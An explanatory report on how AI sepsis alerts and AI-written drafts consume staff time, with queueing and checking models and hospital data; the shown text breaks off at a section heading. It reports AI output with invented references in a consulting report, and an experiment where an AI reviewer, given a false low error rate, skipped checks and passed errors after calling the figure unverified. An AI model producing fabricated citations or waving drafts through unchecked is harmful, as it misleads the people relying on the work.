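# How AI alerts and wrong AI outputs slow clinical and office work

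## How warnings and wrong outputs from AI take up working time

Some artificial intelligence (AI) tools in hospitals and offices send alerts, which are unrequested warnings, such as a pop-up about a patient who may have sepsis. Others produce drafts, which are text or code for a person to check, change and send, such as replies to patients, notes of doctors' visits, business reports and software. Hospitals and companies buy these tools to save time or prevent harm, and the tools often do. But someone has to read each alert or draft and check whether it is right, which takes time even when the tool has made no mistake.

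Checking time is the time a person spends finding out whether an AI warning or output is right. If the check finds an error, correcting or redoing the work is rework, whether the same person does it or someone else does it later. Downstream delay is any time that other people and tasks lose while waiting for the checking or rework. Modi (2026) argues in an opinion article, *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, that much of this effort is new in hospitals. Nurses and doctors used to judge silently how sick a patient was. With an AI risk score on the screen, they may have to look up the data behind the score, acknowledge the score and record whether they agree, even when the patient's condition was already clear.

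### A sepsis alert, from pop-up to bedside

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the body's organs. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, but the signs vary a good deal from patient to patient, so hospitals have long wanted software that detects it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such tool, COMPOSER, which runs in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. Every hour, the system pulls each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines from the electronic record. A neural network, a program that has learned patterns from past patients, uses these to score the patient's risk of sepsis within the next four hours. If the score is above a set threshold, a pop-up listing the main factors behind it appears the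 next time a nurse opens that patient's chart.

The nurse probably opened the chart for something else, so the alert interrupts that task, and the nurse has to find the way back into it later. The nurse reads the alert and picks one of three answers: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. Answering honestly requires a check, which may mean going back through the chart or walking over to look at the patient. The third answer lets the nurse message the doctor from inside the pop-up, which takes up the doctor's time too. The designers sent the alert to nurses because nurses open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and might not have the right chart open.

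Some hospitals set time limits for the bedside response to an alert. Under the protocol in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, the nurse finishes a first assessment within five minutes of the alert, and the core members of a sepsis team reach the bedside within fifteen. To spare the team, the bedside nurse in the children's intensive care unit studied in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* scores the patient first, and everyone gathers for a huddle only if the score is high enough.

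Checking an alert turns into troubleshooting when the worker has to work out why it came. At Duke University Hospital, Sendak and colleagues sent alerts from the Sepsis Watch system to the rapid response nurses because an earlier alert system had worn out the frontline staff (*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, 2020). The nurses then had to persuade doctors by telephone. "We would gather more information to arm ourselves for that phone call," one of them recalled in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

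Other patients wait while all this goes on. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. That pulls nurses away from patients whom staff already know to be at high risk. (Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians and that decisions stay with care teams.)

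An alert can also prompt treatment that another staff member has to stop. In the same article, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, knew that failing kidneys might not clear the fluid, and refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure instead. By then the alert had occupied three people. The problem was that the alert led automatically to treatment, and whether the woman had sepsis hardly mattered to the dispute.

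### An AI-written report, from draft to the colleague who finds the mistake

In an office, the problem usually starts when someone tries to save time. A manager asks a chatbot for a report, skims it and forwards it to a colleague. The colleague reads it and begins to suspect that the text is incoherent or that a figure has no source. Checking the report is slow because the colleague did not write it, and the manager may not be able to explain what a sentence meant if the chatbot wrote it. Someone must then decide who will fix the report.

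*AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, 'workslop' is a giant time suck* (MacLellan, 2025) reports the case of a project manager who received poor AI-made work from their own supervisor. The project manager felt too awkward to ask the supervisor to redo it, so they did the rework themselves, and other projects had to wait. They described this to researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, an online coaching company, who use the term workslop for AI-made work that looks finished but does not advance the task. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* says that colleagues end up doing "the real thinking and clean-up". BetterUp sells training in how to use AI at work, so its survey figures on lost hours should be treated with some care, but this is little reason to doubt that workslop occurs.

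Sometimes colleagues miss a mistake and it reaches whoever uses the work, which makes it an escaped error. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a $290,000 report from the consulting firm Deloitte. After publication, Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law who was outside both the firm and the department, alerted the press to its faults. These included references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported. Deloitte revised the 237-page document and agreed to refund part of the fee. The new version disclosed the use of a generative AI system and said the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, according to a later article in Fortune (2025). KPMG, another consulting firm, had similar trouble with a paper on the benefits of AI, according to *A report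 on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* (Moon, 2026).

### Four faults that cost time in different ways

A false alarm is an alert about a condition that is absent or never develops. It takes up staff time from the interruption through to the bedside check, and sometimes leads to a test as well. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a nurse at UC Davis Health who felt bound to act on a sepsis alert against her own judgment, and the test came back negative. The hospital responded that its protocols are recommendations and that nurses should use their judgment. Two numbers describe how often false alarms happen. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. The number needed to evaluate, which equals 1 divided by the PPV, is how many alerts staff must look into to find one true case. Earlier work had put COMPOSER's PPV at 20.1%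 at the threshold UC San Diego chose, which means looking into about five alerts for each true case.

An accurate alert can still be useless to the person who gets it, because the problem is already known, already treated or someone else's job. A nurse who gets a COMPOSER warning and sees that the team is already acting on it can click "sepsis treatment/workup in progress". Each such alert takes little time, but many of them add up. Modi notes that hospitals often run several AI tools from different vendors inside one record system, and that their alerts can overlap. A second warning about the same patient adds almost no information, but staff still have to acknowledge it. A more accurate model would not prevent these alerts, because they are already accurate. A system that tracks what staff have already done can avoid sending some of them. COMPOSER, for example, sends no alert once staff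 have begun the standard set of sepsis treatments.

When an AI output is unclear, the reader can't tell what it means or what to do about it. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor, the BioButton, that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing and sent notifications when they changed. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that the notifications were vague and that following them up often produced nothing useful. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. The office equivalent is workslop, which a BetterUp researcher describes in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* as documents that are too long, hard to read or short of context. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of what clinicians want from AI tools and found most interest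 in explanations of the case at hand, such as which of this patient's measurements drove the result. Such explanations make an output quicker to check, though they also take time to read.

Incorrect outputs are drafts that contain errors, such as an invented reference, a wrong dose in a visit note or a bug in code. They often look exactly like correct ones. A nurse can often dismiss a false alarm after looking at the patient, but nobody can tell from a well-formed citation whether the paper exists. The checker has to look beyond the draft, by searching for the reference, reading the patient's chart or running tests on the code. The later someone finds the error, the more work may depend on it and need redoing.

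### When people stop checking

Workers who get many irrelevant alerts begin to pay less attention to all of them, which is called alert fatigue. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alert fatigue*, a US government page, describes a clinician who begins to override or ignore further alerts without attending to them. In the short run, this is a sensible way to save time. If four in five alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses all five avoids five checks and wrongly dismisses one alert. The five look alike when the nurse dismisses them.

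Ignoring alerts can put patients in danger. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety primer, describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. Colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts".

Alert fatigue is hard to measure. Many studies count overrides, the alerts that a clinician dismisses without following the recommendation. But overriding a useless alert is the right response, so a high override rate may only mean that the alerts are bad. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They propose looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Fatigue is a likely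 cause if clinicians override every type at the same high rate, but if they override some types much more than others, they may still be reading and judging the alerts, perhaps wrongly.

One common remedy is to suppress further alerts about the same patient for a set time after the first. COMPOSER sends no further alerts for eight hours after a nurse answers "no infection suspected" and for twelve after either of the other answers. This reduces interruptions, but Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. It also means that a patient who worsens during those hours sets off no new warning.

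People can also stop checking a tool because they over-trust it, believing that it errs less often than it does. At Duke, where Sepsis Watch gave no reasons for its flags, one doctor advised coworkers to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians, and a nurse wrongly believed that it searched records for keywords. With drafts, over-trust is perhaps a greater danger than too little trust. An alert requires at least a click, but a person can send on a well-written draft without reading it closely, and nobody will notice the lapse until an error surfaces.

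### Older pop-ups and newer AI alerts

Hospital computers sent warnings long before they ran AI. A rule-based alert fires when a patient's data meet conditions set in advance, such as two drugs on a list of dangerous pairs or a dose above a limit. Older sepsis alerts worked this way, and some hospitals still use them. In the nurse-led protocol with the five-minute assessment, one trigger is a score of at least two on qSOFA, a bedside count of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion.

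An AI alert is based on a risk score from a model trained on past patients' data, and the hospital chooses how high the score must be to alert staff. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested, from the record-system company Epic, recalculates the score every 15 minutes for every patient in the emergency department or on a ward, which gives it many chances to exceed the threshold. Modi argues that AI tools often alert more frequently than the older rules for this reason. However, a model can weigh many measurements together, and its designers can limit when it sends alerts. COMPOSER, for example, marks a patient as indeterminate and sends no alert when the data differ too much from the cases it learned from. Rule-based alerts have the advantage that a nurse who knows the rule can tell why the alert came.

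According to PSNet, much of the research on alert fatigue concerns older kinds of alerts, especially pop-ups about drug interactions and doses. This research is good evidence about how people behave under a stream of warnings, but weaker evidence about how often today's AI tools will be wrong or how long it takes to check them.

### Time lost, time saved, and whose time it is

Judging these tools means asking whether they take up more time than they save, and for whom. For alerts, it also means considering the effect on patients. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital in the five months after the sepsis model COMPOSER went live, compared with 11.4% expected without it. The study was not randomised, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, but a reduction of that size would justify a lot of time spent checking alerts.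 The study did not measure how much time nurses spent on this, or the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that another widely available model produced roughly 24 false alerts for every true one when each prediction was judged separately, and describes this load as unlikely to be sustainable for clinicians in routine care.

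AI that writes drafts or does other work in a person's place is usually meant to save time, but it can be hard to tell whether a reported saving accounts for the time people spend checking the AI's work. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent named Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions. The unit's director credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months, Scientific American reports. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified to the New York City Council that nurses must still check Sofiya's work. The 200 hours are a net saving only if the time spent on those checks has already been subtracted.

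AI can save time for one person and take it from another. The supervisor who sent poor AI work saved time, while the project manager lost it. The Colorado Sun reports that UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, has deliberately moved the checking of sepsis alerts to nurses in an office building in Aurora, who watch as many as 500 patients at a time and can read a chart or look into a room by camera. The bedside staff get fewer interruptions, but the total time spent on alerts includes the remote nurses' hours, which a study that counted only bedside pop-ups would miss.

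## Mathematical models of checking, rework and waiting

Even a complete count of staff hours leaves out the time tasks spend waiting for someone to be free. A patient's question can wait an hour while the nurse who checks AI-written replies corrects an earlier one. Two mathematical models connect checking, errors and delay. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) describes a team whose tasks wait in line, and shows that AI can cut the average time per task and still make the tasks wait longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a person should check a draft and how much is lost by trusting the AI too much. Neither study collected data on human workers, so their results follow from the models' assumptions, and the size of the effect in a real hospital or office remains an open question.

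### How rare, long repairs lengthen a queue

In the queue model, tasks arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) per hour, and the team can supply C hours of human attention per hour. When AI drafts the work, a task takes up this much human time:

T = r + MR

Here r is the time a person spends checking the draft. M equals 1 if the check misses an error that later requires rework, and 0 otherwise. R is the time spent on that rework. The AI's writing time counts as zero because it uses no human attention. Most tasks therefore take only r, and a few take r + R.

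The wait depends on two averages. The first, m, is the mean task time. The second, q, is the mean of the squared task time: square the time each task takes, then average the squares. The mean wait before the team starts on a task is

W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result of queueing theory from the 1930s. As the team's spare capacity, C − λm, shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit. The q in the numerator gives long tasks a very large weight. A five-hour task needs five times as much work as a one-hour task but adds 25 times as much to q, because new tasks are more likely to arrive during a long task and then have longer to wait for it to end.

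In an illustrative example, a task done by hand takes 1 hour on average, with a standard deviation of half an hour. Its squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean) is therefore 0.25. With AI, a person spends 0.3 hours checking each draft, and one draft in ten then needs 5 hours of rework. The mean falls to 0.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.8 hours, which saves 12 minutes a task. But q, the mean of the squared task time, rises from 1.25 to 2.89, because each task that needs rework contributes 5.3² = 28.09, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the others.

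Suppose C = 1, so the team is in effect one person, and a task arrives every two hours on average. The mean wait by hand is 0.5 × 1.25 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.625 hours, or 37.5 minutes. With AI, it is 0.5 × 2.89 / (2 × 0.6) = 1.2 hours, or about 72 minutes. The total time from arrival to completion, including the work itself, is also longer with AI, at about 120 minutes compared with 98 by hand.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Mean wait by hand | Mean wait with AI |
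|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 0.7 | 1.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 0.9 | 5.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 13.2 hours |

At 0.9 tasks an hour, the AI-assisted team has the shorter queue. Working by hand, the team is busy 90% of the time and has little slack, so saving 12 minutes a task helps a great deal. The two lines cross at about 0.87 tasks an hour in this example, and at about 0.76 with Bartolucci and Vivo's slightly different numbers (half an hour of checking and a 15% chance of rework). AI therefore helps a team that is nearly overwhelmed but may slow down one that was coping, which is probably the opposite of what most managers would expect.

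The wait depends as much on how rework is spread across drafts as on the total amount. Suppose that half of all drafts need 1 hour of rework, instead of one in ten needing 5 hours. The mean time per task is still 0.8 hours, but at 0.5 tasks an hour the wait falls to 22 minutes, which is shorter than when the work is done by hand. An AI tool that often makes small mistakes can therefore cause shorter waits than one that rarely makes a large one.

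Some evidence from software suggests that AI work comes in two kinds, work that is easy to review and work that takes a lot of effort. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests made by AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other people review before it goes in. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of them within a minute, and the rest went through a slower process in which 68.7% succeeded. But Dao and colleagues measured effort by counting reviews and comments, and defined "high cost" as the top fifth, so their data can't show how many hours the worst cases took, which is the number required for the queue model.

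### When AI rescues an overloaded team

AI helps most in the last row of the table. At 1.1 tasks an hour, manual work needs 1.1 hours of attention for every hour available, so the backlog keeps growing. With AI, the same tasks need 0.88 hours. The backlog stops growing indefinitely once more than about 45% of tasks go through the AI, though using it for every task gives the shortest wait here. Bartolucci and Vivo prove more generally that if all tasks are alike and both ways of working can keep up, the shortest wait always comes from using AI for every task or for none. Real tasks differ, and a team that could tell in advance which ones suit the AI would do better with a mixture.

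AI can help a team in this way only if checking plus average rework, including rework done by other people, takes less time than doing the job by hand. In the example, a study that measured time only until the checker handed over the draft would record 0.3 hours per task and report a saving of 70%, but the saving is 20% once rework is included. If a different department does the rework, the first team's queue gets shorter, but the delay moves to that department along with the errors.

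### Why busy reviewers might check less

So far every draft has had the same checking time. Bartolucci and Vivo next let reviewers choose, after a glance at warning signs such as vague citations or missing calculations. A reviewer who wants to keep total costs down checks a draft only if the probability of an error is above

θ / (aK)

where θ (theta) is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, counted as delay to the tasks waiting behind; K is the loss if an error escapes; and a is the rate at which checking finds errors. A longer queue raises θ, and so raises the threshold. More drafts go through unread, and those that the reviewer still reads get less time. In one numerical example, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of containing an error would get a check in the first case and none in the second, although errors have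 become more common. Nobody in this model is tired or careless. Reviewers check less because each minute of checking holds up someone else's work.

This result depends on K staying the same when the team gets busy, which is not always plausible. If an escaped error mainly creates repair work for the same team, each hour of repair also delays more work when the queue is long, so θ and K rise together and the threshold hardly moves. The argument is much stronger when the error mainly harms someone outside the team, such as a patient or a customer. It also holds if the repairs fall in a quieter month.

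Data from one software company fit the prediction. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled within ten months, and He and colleagues attribute at least a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI use. Pull requests per reviewer also doubled, while the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

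Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth initially took about 63 hours or more from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, but counting reversals misses many defects. The company had also introduced AI reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, so people may have checked less because AI had already checked the code. The data cannot separate this effect from the pressure of the queue.

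Reviewers might also get used to AI work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments per review fell by 22% between each person's first and last tenth of reviews. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that backlogs were growing as well. Approval rose with the number of AI pull requests a person had reviewed and, after adjusting for that number, hardly rose with the date. This is some evidence for habit over queue pressure, though Yu and colleagues favour a mixture of the two. They had no measure of whether the AI's code had improved, and if it had, approving more and commenting less may have been right.

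### How long a draft is worth checking

The threshold also appears in Lijo's model, which has no queue. A minute of checking costs one minute, whoever else is waiting. Some letters change meaning: q is now the share of drafts that contain an error, and R is the time it takes to repair an error that the checker finds. κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and c is the time an escaped error costs downstream. A person who checks for V minutes finds an existing error with probability

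1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%, with each extra minute finding fewer errors than the one before.

Should the person check at all? In the first moments, each minute of checking has a chance of about q/κ of finding an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. So a minute of checking pays for itself only if q(c − R)/κ is more than 1, which means that the AI's error rate must be above

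q† = κ / (c − R)

Suppose that κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, or ten hours. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, checking costs more time than it saves. If more do, the person should keep checking until the chance that an error remains has dropped to q†. Solving q × e^(−V/κ) = q† gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an AI that errs in 10% of drafts, this is 12.3 minutes. For one that errs in 1%, it is 0.8 minutes.

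In both cases the person stops checking when the remaining risk is 0.85%, so the finished work contains the same share of errors. A better AI saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but does not improve the quality of the finished work until its error rate falls below q†. Below that point, the person no longer checks, and each further improvement in the AI reduces the errors that reach the customer. Quicker checking, by contrast, reduces the number of escaped errors because it lowers q†.

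### Why over-trust looks fast and costs more

Suppose the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts, but a worker believes the rate is 1% and applies the same rule using 1%. The table uses the values above and gives every figure in average minutes per draft.

| | Correct belief (10%) | Over-trust (believes 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Repairing errors found | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Downstream cost of escaped errors | 5.1 | 50.8 |
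| Total | 18.3 | 51.8 |

A manager who timed the two workers would see the second finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner. But 8.5% of that worker's drafts go out with an error, against 0.85% for the first, and once the time lost to errors is counted, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more in total. Someone else may lose all of that time, months later. Lijo shows that a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor f loses κ(f − 1 − ln f) minutes per draft, as long as the worker still checks a little. Overestimating the error rate wastes much less time, only about 7 minutes per draft for a worker who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is.

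People can check too little even when their beliefs are accurate. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result. The worker weighs the consequences for themselves, which may differ from those for the employer. In the example above, suppose a missed error loses the company ten hours but the worker only one. The worker's threshold is then 5/50, or 10%, and a perfectly informed worker would send the drafts out unread. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in someone's ability to spot errors can shift them abruptly from careful checking to none.

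To compare speed with quality, Lijo proposes a break-even defect cost, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra escaped errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the break-even figure is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool saves time overall if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with. Calculating the figure requires only timing the work and auditing the results with and without the tool, so it doesn't depend on the checking model. Lijo applies the same accounting to published trials, including one of software developers by the research group METR.

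### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI model that checked another AI model's drafts. Each draft was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and needed nine lookups to check a whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check thus counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile whenever the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

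With a fixed number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors after one, 48% after three and all of them after nine. The first lookup caught the most, as the model assumes, but this search could be completed, whereas the model's search always leaves some risk. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, whereas the formula for V predicts that checking time rises smoothly. At a stated error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it looked up everything in every review.

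The result on over-trust was clearer. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the drafts and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of all 40. When told the true rate for the same drafts, it let none through. Based on the times in its instructions, over-trust saved a little over 21 minutes per draft but added 135 minutes downstream. It would have broken even if each missed error added about 95 minutes, far below the 600 in the instructions. The reviewer fixed every error exposed by a line it looked at, so all of the harm came from not looking. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

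In another part of the experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so checking its work was wasted effort. A reviewer without information about this record checked every line of 20 of the briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting with the smaller model and then reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model do the work alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

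These results matter for companies that use one AI to check another, which is now common in software, but they are weak evidence about people. The reviewer was a single model whose instructions stated its costs, and following a calculation in a prompt differs from deciding, at the end of a shift, whether to reread a chart.

### How far the assumptions hold

The queue formula treats a team of ten, for example, as one person who works ten times as fast, so a five-hour repair stops all other work for half an hour. In a real office, one person would do the repair while the other nine carried on, and waits would usually be shorter than the formula gives. The formula better describes a team that depends on one senior specialist, because every hard case and every repair has to go through that person. Bartolucci and Vivo recognise this and suggest a version with separate junior and senior stages,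 in which AI could reduce the juniors' workload but overload the seniors.

The formula also assumes that the team finishes each task before starting the next and does any rework right after the check. In practice, an error may come back weeks later. If the rework in the example returned as a separate job at a random time, the mean wait would fall only from 72 minutes to about 65. Whether staff can interrupt a task matters far more. Staff who put a long repair aside whenever a quick check comes in, as emergency nurses do all day, can keep most waits short, though the repair takes longer to finish.

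The model also simplifies by assuming random arrivals, whereas work often comes in bursts before deadlines or at shift changes. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make AI's disadvantage worse, but their approximation for bursty arrivals suggests that bursts reduce it. Both queues lengthen, but the wait grows more for whichever way of working leaves the team busier, which is manual work. If the gaps between arrivals in the example have three times the variance of purely random ones, the waits are about 98 minutes by hand and 104 with AI. These two figures are rough because the approximation is most reliable for very busy teams.

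In the model, the length of the rework also does not depend on how long the reviewer checks. If a careful check finds the worst errors first, the errors it misses will take less time to repair, and long delays will become rarer.

The checking model's neat results depend on its exponential curve for finding errors. Lijo tried two other curves, and the logarithmic rule for checking time failed with both. Over-trust still never led to better work, and in 11 of 12 comparisons it made work strictly faster and worse. The result about over-trust is therefore more robust than the exact checking times.

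Human attention causes a more serious problem, because it seems to change with the error rate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling items missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Where one item in ten was a target, individuals missed 51.1% of targets on average. If checking AI drafts works the same way, κ rises as the AI gets better, because people find rare errors harder to spot. Escaped errors might then be more common than the model allows, even among people who know the true error rate.

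*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which an AI's advice to physicians became less reliable as the session went on. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

Human experiments also support the link between trust and checking. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters using boxes drawn by a mock AI. As the boxes became more accurate, people worked faster and did better overall, but they more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Those who overestimated the AI's accuracy were much worse at finding targets it had missed. In a survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, those who trusted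 AI drafts more checked them less completely, although this could reflect either carelessness or sensible choices about what to check.

People can also trust a system too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reviews earlier research on automated diagnosis and concludes that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. In Lijo's terms, they under-trust it, so they check its output unnecessarily. The same worker might well doubt a good tool and also fail to notice when it gets worse.

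### Measurements that would test the models

To test the queue model, an organisation would record when each task arrived, when someone started it, and all the human time it used, including rework in later weeks and by other teams. It could then calculate m and q, predict the wait and compare it with the actual wait. The prediction would fail if waits depended on the average time per task and occasional long repairs had no additional effect. Measuring q requires a large sample because, in the example, the one task in ten that needs rework accounts for 97% of it. A sample of 20 tasks has a 12% chance of including no such task, in which case AI-assisted work would appear to take 0.3 hours every time.

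The claim that busy reviewers check less needs an experiment. Researchers could give reviewers similar drafts while randomly making the queue behind them short or long. If checking time falls when the queue is long, among people with equal experience, that supports Bartolucci and Vivo. If it falls with every draft a person reads, however short the queue, habit is the better explanation. Researchers could also vary who repairs the errors that reviewers miss, since reviewers who must repair their own should reduce their checking less.

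Researchers could test the checking model by varying the AI's error rate, telling people the true rate, and having someone who doesn't know the conditions audit the finished work. The model predicts that each tenfold increase in the error rate adds the same number of minutes to the check, and that the share of escaped errors stays the same. The model is wrong about quality if people who know the true rate deliver work with fewer errors whenever the AI improves, even while checking is still worthwhile. To test over-trust, researchers could tell a second group that the AI is better than it is. The model would fail if this group worked faster with no more escaped errors.

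An employer who wants to stop checking altogether needs to show that the error rate is below q†. With the values above, being 95% confident of this takes 352 consecutive audited drafts of the same kind of work without an error.

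## False alarms from sepsis alerts in hospitals

Researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, on the records of more than 450,000 hospital visits. In every test, most of its alerts were false alarms. Staff would have to investigate between four and 69 alerts to find one true case, depending on the hospital and the counting method.

### How the Epic Sepsis Model raises an alert

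Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted risk factors. Version 2, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It uses 66 features of the patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medicines. A hospital can retrain version 2 on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report.

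Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. For first trials, Epic suggested a threshold of 25. Scores above the threshold trigger an alert that prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis.

The model scores a patient 96 times in a full day. Scores from the first hour are unreliable if the patient has not yet had a blood count, so Epic advises leaving them out. In 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, the patient already had sepsis by then, and the model had no usable prediction for any of these cases.

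### Six false alarms for each true one

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The model calculated scores without showing them to staff, so its alerts could not change the care that the researchers were measuring. Patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of stays. At the threshold of 25, counting each stay once, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 87.6% of those without it (its specificity).

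These three figures are enough to work out the positive predictive value (PPV). Of every 1,000 stays, 33 involve sepsis and 967 do not. The model flags about 20 of the 33 (62%) and about 120 of the 967 (12.4%).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

As a formula:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

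About 14% of the alerts (20/140) are true, which is six false alarms for each true one. Tuttle and colleagues give 14.5%, using the unrounded figures.

The PPV is low mainly because sepsis is rare. The model wrongly flags only 12.4% of patients without sepsis, but there are 29 such patients for every patient with it. For half the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the model could flag only about 2% of patients without sepsis. The absence of an alert only slightly raises the chance that a patient does not have sepsis, from 96.7% for a patient picked at random to 98.5%.

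The same threshold can also perform very differently from one patient group to another. At Tufts, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet the PPV was lower in the older group (13.7% vs. 22.9%). The threshold flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, probably because age and long-term illness raise the score. In the younger group, it flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis but missed nearly two-thirds of sepsis cases.

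A larger silent test gave similar results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, followed 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, which had trained version 2 on their own patients. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of visits. Staff would have needed to evaluate 8.7 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The PPV never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that very few patients reached.

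### Results from four health systems

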